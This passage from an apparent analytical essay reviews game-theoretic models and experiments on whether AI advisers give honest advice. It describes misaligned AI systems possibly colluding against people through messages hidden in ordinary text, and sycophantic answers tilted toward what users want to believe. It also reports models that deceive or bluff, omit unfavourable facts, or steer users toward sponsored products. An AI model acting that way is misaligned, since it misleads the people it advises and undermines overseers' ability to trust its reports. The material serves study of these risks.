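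Shared flaws also matter when the user is unsure of her advisers' aims. Suppose each adviser in the proposal example is aligned with probability 0.5 and is otherwise an advocate. The user adopts the proposal only if all the advisers recommend it, so one aligned adviser is enough to stop a bad proposal. The table compares independent advisers with advisers that have a 30 per cent chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all advocates. Each adviser's overall probability of being aligned is 0.5 in both cases.

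| Number of advisers | Average payoff if independent | Average payoff with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Very many | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With a possible shared flaw, three advisers are almost as good as a hundred. (If some advisers might be hostile, she should not require unanimity, because a single hostile one could block every good contract.)

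Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These shared mistakes don't establish that the models would also share aims.

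### Whether misaligned advisers would collude

The theorems assume that advisers change their rules one at a time, so they don't rule out collusion. If the condition holds exactly and every adviser has a positive weight, no joint plan can make all the advisers better off than full revelation would, because the weighted sum of their payoffs rises and falls with the user's payoff. Side payments can change this. Advisers with biases of +0.2 and −0.1 satisfy the condition, but if they could compensate each other, their combined payoff would be highest when the user set aside $500 too much, so they would act like a single adviser with their average bias, 0.05.

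People who hope to play misaligned AI systems off against each other argue that systems whose aims differ from ours will probably have different aims from one another too. Each would then have something to gain by exposing the others. Users could also make it harder for the systems to reach agreements by giving each one a single task, with no memory of earlier tasks and no information about who is asking.

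Sceptics reply that advanced systems may be able to bargain with each other much more easily than with people, perhaps through messages hidden in ordinary text. Systems that reason alike might not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do. They could cooperate against people without sharing any goal, provided they could divide the gains.

The benefit of consulting several systems depends on whether they are opposed on the question the user is asking. Two systems with very different goals might both be biased towards advising her to give them more access or less supervision. But systems that differ only in which supplier they favour would be opposed when she asks which supplier to use. Competition therefore seems more promising for choices between products than for questions about how far to trust AI.

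### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about a question while a human judge picks the winner. Each system aims only to win. According to Collina and colleagues, the hope is that honesty will be the equilibrium strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

If the judge can't verify anything, the debaters are in the same position as the two opposed advocates without commitment, and in equilibrium her verdict doesn't depend on the truth. Debate can help only if she can check part of what they tell her. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses and is good only if all of them are safe. If it is bad, the debater arguing against it can point to an unsafe clause, and the judge has to check only that one.

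The judge must be able to assess whichever clause the debaters choose. If she would wrongly reject 2 of the 100 clauses in a good contract, a debater who knows her weaknesses will always point to one of those two and win. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey (2019) modelled simple debates in which each side reveals individual facts to a judge, and argued that even these can give debaters reasons to confuse the judge or stall.

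A dishonest debater may also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. To address this, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 in which, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The judge still has to correctly assess the smaller claims that the outcome depends on.

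## What does training for reward or approval lead an adviser to say?

An AI debater aims to win because its training rewards winning. Most of the models so far give the adviser an aim and assume that it works out which message serves that aim best. A trained system instead tends to repeat whatever earned reward in the past, so its advice depends on what the reward measured and how people responded during training.

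### An adviser that learns by trial and error

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen put a learning algorithm in the adviser's place in the repair game. Suppose the best amount to set aside is one of 21 values, from $0 to $10,000 in steps of $500. The adviser uses *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. After sending a message, it moves the estimate for that message in that state slightly towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. The algorithm doesn't account for how using a message in one state changes what the message means in the others.

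The receiver knows the adviser's current policy, including how often it experiments, and always gives the best response to it. She can't tell whether a particular message is an experiment.

If the adviser and the receiver want the same thing, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the adviser sends messages at random, and by chance it starts sending one of them slightly more often when the right amount is $2,000. The receiver responds to that message with slightly less than her usual $5,000. This raises the adviser's reward when the right amount is low and reduces it when the right amount is high, so the adviser learns to send the message more often in the first case and less often in the second, and the message comes to mean that the right amount is low.

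Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can settle only on policies in which no message covers two separate ranges, the middle state has messages of its own, and neighbouring groups of states that share a message differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst such policy reveals amounts from $4,500 to $5,500 exactly and pools the rest in groups of two, three and then four towards each end, so every amount from $0 to $1,500 gets the same message. Even this policy gives the receiver 98 per cent of the payoff gain from full revelation. This minimum share approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

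In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the lowest result was exactly this 98 per cent. Simulations that began with complete honesty ended between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent. None stayed completely honest, because the adviser sometimes experiments with messages. A receiver who reads "$500" knows the message might be an experiment, so she sets aside slightly more than $500. The adviser can correct this by sending the message for a lower amount, but that makes her still more cautious about low messages. The adviser ends up sending the same message for the lowest amounts.

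### Inflation that never settles

Suppose the adviser wants the receiver to set aside $1,000 too much. Learning never settles on any equilibrium of the game if the adviser's bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring amounts (here, more than $250). Calvano and colleagues simulated what happens instead.

For the highest amounts, the adviser settles on one or a few shared messages. Below a cutoff, its messages identify the amount almost exactly, but their meanings keep changing. When the right amount is $2,000, the adviser wants the receiver to set aside $3,000, so it learns to send a message that previously meant a higher amount. It does the same for the other amounts below the cutoff. The message for the lowest amount gradually falls out of use, until the adviser sends it only as an experiment. The receiver then learns nothing from it and sets aside about $5,000. That response suits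 the adviser when the right amount is near the middle, so it starts using the message for those amounts, and the cycle continues.

The learning adviser and the receiver keep adjusting to each other, like the exaggerating shop assistant and its customers. The adviser always has a reason to change its messages, but it changes them gradually and the receiver keeps up, so the messages can stay more precise than in equilibrium. With biases of $1,000 and $2,000, both the adviser and the receiver did better on average than in the most informative equilibrium.

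Letting experimentation fade very slowly nearly always leads to full revelation when the adviser's and user's interests are aligned, but if the adviser is biased, fading too slowly eventually lowers the adviser's payoff. A developer who doesn't know whether its system is biased therefore can't choose a speed that is best in both cases.

The result for biased advisers depends heavily on the receiver. It also holds in an extension where she learns the adviser's policy, provided she learns faster than the adviser. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if she learned more slowly, the messages might become increasingly extreme or collapse into babbling. A person who learned to interpret last year's model and now uses this year's seems closer to the slower receiver. The adviser is also very simple. It keeps a separate entry for every state and message, whereas a language model generalises from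 one question to another.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had both the adviser and the receiver learn by Q-learning. They simulated 51 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each level and up to ten million rounds per run. Play came close to the most informative equilibrium, and at intermediate biases the adviser revealed somewhat more than that equilibrium allows. When many advisers and receivers were matched at random, they all learned a common language. The algorithms communicated considerably more than people do in laboratory versions of the game.

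These runs settled, unlike those of Calvano and colleagues, probably because experimentation fell to zero and the receiver adjusted no faster than the adviser. Both studies suggest that learning by reward does not by itself make a moderately biased adviser uninformative. But in both, the receiver has learned or already knows what the adviser's messages mean, and few users get thousands of rounds of practice with known outcomes.

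### Rewarding advice that looks helpful

In these simulations, the adviser's reward depends on what the receiver does. But developers of chat assistants often reward answers based on what people think of them when they read them. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models such an assistant, whose payoff depends on the facts and the conversation, but not on what the user later does or how it turns out for her.

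Suppose a user is considering a laptop that may or may not be fast and may or may not be durable, with all four combinations equally likely. Buying it is worth 2 to her if it is both fast and durable, and −1 otherwise. Not buying is worth 0. Buying is worth −0.25 on average, so without advice she doesn't buy. The assistant knows both features but can mention only one, and a prohibitive penalty keeps it from saying anything false. Its reward is how much the fact it mentions raises her expected payoff, calculated as if she still considers the other feature equally likely to be good or bad.

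If she learns that the laptop is fast, buying it seems to be worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the assistant earns 0.5. If she learns that it isn't fast, she still doesn't buy, and the assistant earns nothing. So the assistant mentions a good feature whenever there is one, which is in three of the four cases. A user who understands this concludes only that at least one feature is good. The chance that both are good is one third, so buying is worth (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0 and the advice has no value to her.

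| Which true feature the assistant mentions | When a user who follows the advice buys | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A bad one if there is one | Only if both are good | 0.50 |
| One chosen at random | If the one mentioned is good | 0.25 |
| The one that seems most helpful | Unless both are bad | 0 |

The assistant gains nothing from a sale, yet it recommends the laptop much as an advocate would. It doesn't lie, so checking its statements would reveal nothing wrong. In this example, a trusting user loses nothing on average. But if her loss from a disappointing laptop were 1.5 instead of 1, a good feature would still seem to justify buying, and she would lose 0.25 on average by following the advice.

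Immorlica and colleagues suggest that collecting ratings only after users have acted might avoid this problem. The assistant would then get higher ratings by mentioning the bad feature, provided users found out how good the laptop was before rating the advice.

### Telling users what they would like to believe

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user thinks she is. The AI has better information than she does about a fact that matters to her, and it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

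A sophisticated user expects the tilt and corrects for the predictable part. She still learns less than she would from an accurate adviser, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes the AI's accommodation of her political preferences for factual information, so those preferences distort her factual beliefs. In the model, this leads to polarisation and radicalisation. More sophisticated users interpret the advice better, but their sophistication can make the advice itself worse.

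The distortion does the least damage when a user's preferences and prior beliefs agree, and the most when they diverge. For example, someone who hopes a tax cut would raise growth but suspects it wouldn't is more at risk than someone who both hopes and believes it would.

An experiment suggests that such an adviser can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a moderately sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with its user, made participants more accurate on tasks with objective answers. It also made their choices less polarised, although sycophancy on its own increased polarisation. Only 6 of 249 experts had predicted this combination. The paper attributes it to the AI raising considerations people have neglected, since someone who leans one way is more likely to have neglected a point on the other side. Participants may also have discounted some of the flattery. These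 results are compatible with Egorov and Sonin's model, where the AI also values accuracy, but they suggest that the harm depends on how strongly training favours approval over accuracy.

### Answers judged side by side

Developers often collect approval by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a rater choosing between two chatbots. One is grounded, meaning that it has the information needed to answer the question, while the other has none and must make up an answer. Each chatbot is rewarded only for being chosen. The rater wants to choose the grounded one and doesn't know which it is, but she has a rough idea of the right answer.

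Suppose the question is how much a repair will cost, every amount from $0 to $10,000 is equally likely, and the rater's own estimate is off by at most $2,500. She can reject any answer more than $2,500 from her estimate. A truthful answer from the grounded chatbot always passes. An invented answer of $5,000 passes half the time, while one of $10,000 passes only a quarter of the time. If the rater tossed a coin whenever both chatbots' answers passed, the ungrounded chatbot would do best to say $5,000 every time. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this tendency to give safe answers as a form of sycophancy.

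In the best equilibrium for the rater, she removes the pull towards safe answers by favouring the more extreme answer when both pass. By the paper's formulas, an invented $5,000 wins 42 per cent of the time if it passes, and an invented $10,000 wins 83 per cent. The larger figure passes less often, so the ungrounded chatbot wins about 21 per cent of comparisons with either. It therefore has no reason to prefer safe answers and can spread its inventions over the whole range in the same proportions as true answers. This makes two passing answers equally likely to be right, so the rater loses nothing by favouring the extreme one. The grounded chatbot's best strategy is to tell the truth.

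The rater then picks the grounded chatbot 79 per cent of the time. As long as she must choose one of the two, she couldn't do better by committing to a different rule or by having the chatbots debate. But she knows for certain which answer is right only 58 per cent of the time.

Hörner and Onuchic also find cases where invented answers cluster around what the rater expects. This happens when true answers are concentrated enough in the middle, and when one chatbot has a better reputation. If the rater thought one chatbot was twice as likely as the other to be the grounded one, the favored chatbot would invent only answers between $2,500 and $7,500 when it was ungrounded. Its rival would still use the full range.

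Truthful reporting is one of many equilibria, including babbling, and it depends on how raters decide close cases. If the reward were instead proportional to the rater's belief that a chatbot was grounded, two passing answers would earn the same and the incentive to give safe answers would return. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that human preference data rewards answers that match users' beliefs. Real raters may therefore favour the familiar answer in close cases, the opposite of what the equilibrium requires. The model also assumes that exactly one chatbot is grounded, but if both answers come from the same AI model, both or neither may be grounded.

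### Better advice for those who need it less

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) trained advisers and receivers together when their rewards conflicted. Before each episode, the adviser commits to a reporting rule that the receiver can see, unlike in cheap talk, where the adviser makes no commitment.

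The first test had a professor who wants every student hired and a recruiter who wants only the strong ones, who are a third of the total. As with the committed advocate in the proposal example, the professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The learning algorithm came close, recommending 45 per cent of the weak ones. It also often used the same rule with the labels nearly reversed, so that not being recommended was the good sign. The recruiter earned 0.06 on average, compared with 0.33 with an honest professor.

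In the second test, the receiver moves around a grid of 100 squares and earns a point for each apple it collects. The adviser sees the whole grid and may prefer diamonds. It chooses a probability p of recommending the best move for the receiver, and otherwise recommends the best move for itself. In theory it should choose the lowest p at which the receiver does at least as well by listening as on its own. If the receiver would earn 50 from ideal advice, 10 from self-serving advice and 20 on its own, p must be at least (20 − 10)/(50 − 10), or one quarter. If the receiver would earn less than 10 on its own, the adviser can set p to zero.

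The receiver's average scores, which come to roughly the number of apples minus 21, fit this reasoning:

| What the adviser wants | Receiver sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver sees about 50% of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | −20.8 | 11.7 |
| Apples only | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Mostly apples | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| Both equally | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| Mostly diamonds | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| Diamonds only | −6.3 | 35.3 |
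| As few apples as possible | −6.2 | 31.8 |

When the receiver could see little, and so depended most on the advice, the adviser typically learned to set p to zero. When the receiver could see more, the advice favoured the receiver more, unless the two sides' interests were too far apart. Egorov and Sonin reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice.

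Letting an adviser demand a share of the receiver's score can make its advice more accurate without helping the receiver. When Sreenivas and Larson tested this, an adviser whose interests were reasonably similar to the receiver's usually gave good advice and took most of the proceeds. When the adviser wanted mostly diamonds and the receiver saw little of the grid, the receiver collected 46 apples instead of 31, but the score it kept fell from 11.0 to 3.8.

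### Which misaligned advisers these rewards produce

Training that rewards what users do, such as buying a product or spending time on a platform, should produce an advocate or an adviser with a steady bias. Training for approval should instead produce a bias that varies with the user. The same assistant may favour a tax cut with one user and oppose it with another, so neither can learn much about its bias from the other's experience. Consulting a second assistant trained in the same way won't cancel the bias, because both lean towards what the user wants to hear. A user might learn more by asking again while claiming the opposite preference. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can use a similar method, varying stated preferences and prior beliefs separately, to measure how far an AI's answers respond to the facts.

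None of these approval rewards would produce a hostile adviser, because none of them rises when the user does badly. Sreenivas and Larson include an adviser that loses a point for every apple, but they chose that reward themselves. The receiver still did better with this adviser than alone. This need not contradict the result that a known hostile adviser is useless, because a hostile adviser in cheap talk could answer at random, while this one had to recommend either the receiver's best move or its own.

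These models also assume that the adviser pursues the reward it was trained on. An adviser that generalised badly could pursue something else and be misaligned in ways the reward doesn't predict, so the models give no estimate of how likely a hostile adviser is. They also can't produce the patient advocate, which gives honest advice until the stakes are high enough to make misleading the receiver worthwhile, because no receiver in them uses an adviser's past record to decide how far to trust it. Training on long tasks with the same user could reward that kind of patience.

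## What do language models say when they are given a bias in these games?

A language model enters a cheap-talk game with a language and any dispositions left by its training, whereas the learning advisers in the last section started without a language and learned their habits by playing. Researchers usually test a language model by writing the bias into the prompt and comparing the model's messages with the equilibrium.

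### The repair game with a stated bias

In a preprint they have since extended, Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models on the repair game. They gave each model the state as a number between 0 and 1, both sides' payoffs and the model's bias, and asked it to send the receiver one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. In one version of the prompt they only stated the payoffs, in another they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in a third they told it that accuracy and honesty were important.

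They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Including some follow-up tests, they made 39,569 calls to the models.

To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal parts, each $500 wide in the repair example. They then calculated the *normalised mutual information*, which is 1 if the message always identifies the right part and 0 if it reveals nothing. At b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.183, because its two messages only separate amounts below $2,600 from amounts above. The models' messages scored 0.815, which is about as much information as they would carry if they identified one of eleven or twelve equally likely ranges.

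An earlier version of the preprint, which covered only the four older models, put the score at b = 0.12 slightly lower. It shows how the messages changed with the bias:

| Bias b | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Typical report when the right amount is θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | θ |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.00θ + 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.99θ + 0.035 |
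| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.97θ + 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.90θ + 0.130 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they stayed far more informative than in equilibrium. The models reported roughly the right amount plus their bias. When the right amount was $2,000 and the bias was $1,200, a typical report was about $3,100. A receiver who knows the pattern can infer the right amount, while one who takes the report literally sets aside $1,100 too much. Even the literal receiver does better than in the most informative equilibrium, just as she did when she let the adviser set the budget.

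Telling the models to maximise their payoff made little difference. For the four older models, the information scores under this prompt and the honesty prompt differed by less than 0.04, and which was higher depended on how the researchers decoded the messages.

### How the analysis could have reversed the result

The researchers used a statistical decoder in place of a receiver. It learns which states go with some of the messages, then estimates the states behind the rest. One decoder represented each message by its *embedding*, a list of numbers that roughly represents what a text means. Embeddings are useful for telling whether two sentences are about the same thing, but a decoder can't recover the value of a string such as "0.0592" from them, and nearly all the messages were numbers of this kind.

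With the embedding decoder, the older models' messages scored 0.30 on average across the four positive biases. The equilibrium average is 0.32, so a researcher who relied on this decoder could have concluded that the models were playing the equilibrium almost exactly. Decoders that read the number gave 0.70 or 0.86, depending on the method. The mistake showed up in a check at zero bias, where the models were plainly stating the truth but the embedding decoder accounted for only 53 per cent of the variation in the state.

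Hasani Balyani and colleagues also found a fault in the method they had planned to use for counting cells. It chose the number of ranges that best fitted the data, with a penalty of 5.3 for each extra range. But the total squared variation in 200 states is only about 17, and splitting them into two ranges leaves about 4, so a third range could never reduce the variation by more than the penalty. The method would have found at most two cells whatever messages the models sent. At b = 0.12, where the equilibrium has two cells, this would have looked like a perfect match. The researchers now require any such method to find the correct number of cells for a simulated sender that plays the equilibrium exactly.

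Other studies that compare language models with an equilibrium could make similar mistakes. Before accepting that a model is being strategically vague, a reader should check that the decoder would have recognised a precise message.

### Finding the equilibrium when given a hint

In another test, the researchers told each model how many cells the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. In a control, they gave a number two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each model's message named a correct equilibrium range, giving the lowest and highest rates across the four positive biases.

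| Model | Told the correct number of cells | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four older models | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models can therefore often calculate the boundaries once they know how many there are. A model that had worked out the whole equilibrium could have ignored the impossible number and named a correct range, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash did this regularly.

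Following the hint also made the models worse off. At b = 0.01, the adviser's average loss is 0.0001 if the receiver learns the state exactly and 0.0034 in the equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on a receiver who discounts precise claims, but no receiver was discounting the models' claims while they chose their messages, because the researchers fitted the decoder afterwards. The models lost nothing by being informative, so the result doesn't show that they would resist a temptation to be vague.

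### Informative reports and honest ones

A report of $3,100 when the right amount is $2,000 is false if the receiver reads it as a statement of the right amount, even though the preprint's title calls the advisers truthful. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which examines what models say about their own intended moves, counts a misstatement as deception if the speaker has a rational incentive to make it. By that standard, adding the bias to the report would also be deception, because an adviser that expects to be believed gets exactly the action it wants by doing so.

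The pattern has at least two explanations. A model with no aversion to lying would report θ + b if it predicted that the receiver would take the number literally. An adviser in the version of the repair game with a cost of lying would also add b across most of the range, predicting that the receiver will subtract it, if it gave that cost the same weight as its usual loss. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that the receiver will subtract b. The first kind of model should then add 2b, while the second should still add b.

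People also reveal more than the theory predicts. In Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang's 2006 laboratory test of Crawford and Sobel's game, senders conveyed less information as interests diverged, but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. One family of explanations, *level-k* reasoning, starts with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A slightly more strategic sender adds the bias, a slightly more strategic receiver subtracts it, and most people stop after a step or two. The language models' reports match the first step, where the sender adds the bias.

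Human behaviour is closer to the theory in some other games. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* had participants recommend one of two products to a customer who could also buy nothing, and found behaviour largely consistent with cheap-talk predictions. The choice of game may also matter for language models. A model that has just read a number can easily add a small amount to it and pass it on. The preprint's test did not include an advocate, and none of its biases was large enough for the theory to predict babbling.

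Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested small language models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without an exchange of messages before each round. The models switched between their two actions from one round to the next 19 per cent of the time with messages and 64 per cent of the time without. But the messages were about what each model intended to do, and neither player had information that the other needed. The study is therefore evidence that unenforceable messages affect how models act, but it provides little evidence about whether models give accurate advice.

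### When the receiver can check some claims

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which a sender has stronger reasons to mislead. In one version, the sender represents a job applicant and knows 12 or 24 facts about the applicant, all of which the receiver tries to infer. Half of the facts can be checked, but the receiver can make only a limited number of checks, and each one lowers its payoff. The sender gains if the receiver is accurate about some facts and too optimistic about others. The sender's payoff falls with each claim it makes, and falls further if a check exposes a lie. Other versions involve insurance claims and used cars.

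Five models played every combination of sender and receiver, with 90 episodes per pairing at each size of game. Payoffs could range from −1 to 1:

| Model | Average payoff as sender | Average payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi was among the best senders and a weak receiver, while Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and the pattern disappears if all five models count equally. A pattern among the other four is weak evidence for a general trade-off, though it does suggest that users shouldn't assume a model that argues well will also be good at judging another model's arguments.

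To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok advise GPT-5 mini under two further sets of rules. In the pure cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver could check nothing. Grok lied much more, both about the facts that had previously been checkable and about the others. In the disclosure version, the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact Grok mentioned. Grok largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk, where it also became more suspicious of true claims. These comparisons involve a single pair of models. The cheap-talk version also removed the cost of making claims, which may explain part of the increase in lying.

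When evidence costs the sender little, a careful receiver assumes that any missing facts are unfavorable, but the models seldom did. In the larger game, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. As receivers, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini assumed roughly average values for the missing facts. This is partly reasonable, since a sender that pays for each claim may leave out good news to save money. But even a user who can check everything an assistant tells her still needs to ask what it has left out.

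Unlike the other senders, GPT-4.1 mini relied entirely on omission. It scored zero for false claims of either kind and earned only slightly less than the best senders.

### When people receive the advice

In the experiments described so far, a program or another model received the messages. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

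| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

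The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. Participants could learn from the warning and labels much of what a receiver in the theory would need to know about the adviser's bias, yet most of them still chose a sponsored book. This choice may not have harmed them, since participants whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others did when the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for it.

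Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two providers of the same index fund, one of which was clearly wrong because it always left them with less money after fees. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If the two cases are equally common, the advice lowers the share by about 3 points on average. In theory, advice from an adviser that promotes a provider at random is worthless to a careful receiver. The advice was also roughly worthless to these participants on average, though it changed many of their decisions.

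Presenting the chatbot as the product of a bank with an interest in the choice didn't weaken its influence. Human advisers who earned a commission had less influence than the bank's chatbot, which helped people by 9.9 points more when promoting the better provider and harmed them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. The gap was smaller, but remained, when the human advisers worked in finance.

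People don't always act on advice they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ across the three groups. People may be easier to steer on fund fees, which they find hard to compare, than on how much they want to give.

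### A stated bias and an acquired aim

A prompt that gives a model a bias of 0.12 describes a role, and the model may treat it as an arithmetic exercise without having any stake in the payoffs. Llama, for example, correctly stated which action each side wanted in only 1 of 15 test questions, so its informative reports may only repeat the number in the prompt. By contrast, an aim acquired through training would influence what a model says without anyone mentioning it. That aim might also vary with the topic, and neither the developer nor the user would know its size.

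This matters less if the aim only adds a small, steady exaggeration. A user who thinks her adviser adds either nothing or $1,200, with equal probability, can subtract $600 and lose just 0.0036 on average. She has more to fear from a patient adviser that misleads her only on the questions that matter most to its aim. Such an adviser would have least reason to mislead in a test that is described as a communication game and has no stakes outside it, so informative messages there should hardly change α.

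The opposing view is that current models are disposed to report what they know, which the basic cheap-talk model leaves out. Developers train assistants to be accurate across many kinds of conversations, and one sentence about payoffs may not override that training. This would explain why the honesty and payoff prompts produced such similar messages, and why GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims even though lying could have raised its payoff. If the disposition is strong and holds outside the laboratory, the equilibrium results are too pessimistic about AI advice.

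But models readily deceive in other settings. The model in the Confidence Game bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks when the prompt permitted it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models competing over a shared resource deceived one another even without explicit permission to lie, and more often with it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) discusses an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after only a mild hint from the company deploying them. It also reports that twelve models stopped making such recommendations when the user briefly asked for a table.

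A chatbot that avoids stating falsehoods could still do much of this steering, since it can promote a book or a flight through what it chooses to mention. The repair game can't reveal this selectivity because the adviser reports only one number. A more direct test would be to train a model on a reward for sales, leave the reward out of the prompt, and have the model advise people on contracts whose quality the researchers know. The researchers could then measure what the model leaves out and what it gets wrong, and whether either changes as the contracts get larger.

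## What follows for questions whose answers nobody can check?

Researchers can test an adviser on contracts whose quality they already know, but not on how much an animal's suffering should count or whether a safety argument for a new AI system has overlooked something. On such questions, the user lacks the benefits that checking provides elsewhere.

### What proof and random checks achieve

Suppose a seller's assistant wants a buyer to pay as much as possible for a used machine. The machine is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10,000, and the buyer pays what she expects it to be worth. She knows that the assistant has an inspection report proving the value. If she offered $5,000 whenever the assistant kept quiet, it would show her the report for every machine worth more than that. Silence would then mean a value below $5,000, so she would offer $2,500, and the assistant would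 start showing the reports for machines worth between $2,500 and $5,000. This continues until she takes silence to mean that the machine is worthless. The argument works even if α is zero. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of it in 1981.

The buyer has to be sceptical, which several language models in Mahmud and colleagues' verification game were not. She must also be sure that the assistant has the report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that an adviser that might have no evidence can hide bad news. Suppose the assistant has a report three quarters of the time. In equilibrium, it hides any report that puts the machine's value below $3,333. Half of the silent assistants have no report, and their machines are worth $5,000 on average, while the other half are hiding one, and their machines average $1,667. The buyer therefore offers $3,333 when she hears nothing. If no reports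 existed, she would offer $5,000 for every machine.

Checks can also work after the adviser has spoken. Suppose an advocate gains 1 from a lie that nobody detects. With probability q, a check exposes the lie, and the advocate then gains nothing and incurs a penalty F. Its average payoff from lying is (1 − q) − qF, so it is honest if qF is at least 1 − q. The penalty must be at least 1 at q = 0.5, 9 at q = 0.1, and 99 at q = 0.01. At q = 0, no penalty is enough. The penalty must also grow with the gain from lying, so a penalty just large enough to deter a lie worth 1 won't deter a lie worth 2.

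The adviser must be unable to predict which answers the user will check. If a user checks a tenth of all answers and the adviser can tell which ones, q is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. The adviser can often tell from a question's subject that nobody can check the answer.

### The argument against relying on the advice

The case against trusting an AI adviser on such questions runs as follows:

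1. The adviser can't prove its answer, and nobody will later discover whether it was right.
2. Without proof, an aligned adviser has no message that a misaligned one couldn't also send.
3. Without later discovery, no penalty can depend on whether the answer was right, and no adviser can earn a reputation by being right about such questions.
4. The value of the advice therefore depends on the α that the user starts with.
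5. She has no good grounds for a high α here, because her evidence comes from questions that people can check, and a misaligned adviser has reason to answer those well.

She should therefore give the advice little weight.

Several writers on AI safety defend parts of this argument without using sender-receiver games. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, considers a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. The model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail but be unable to report them. He warns that "there may be many facts this model 'knows' that I can't easily access." Developers could reward the model for plausible answers about her thoughts, but this would reward a model that predicts which answer its trainers will find most believable as well as one that reports what it has inferred. Because training on such questions can't distinguish the two models, the example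 supports the fifth premise without assuming that the system planned to deceive anyone.

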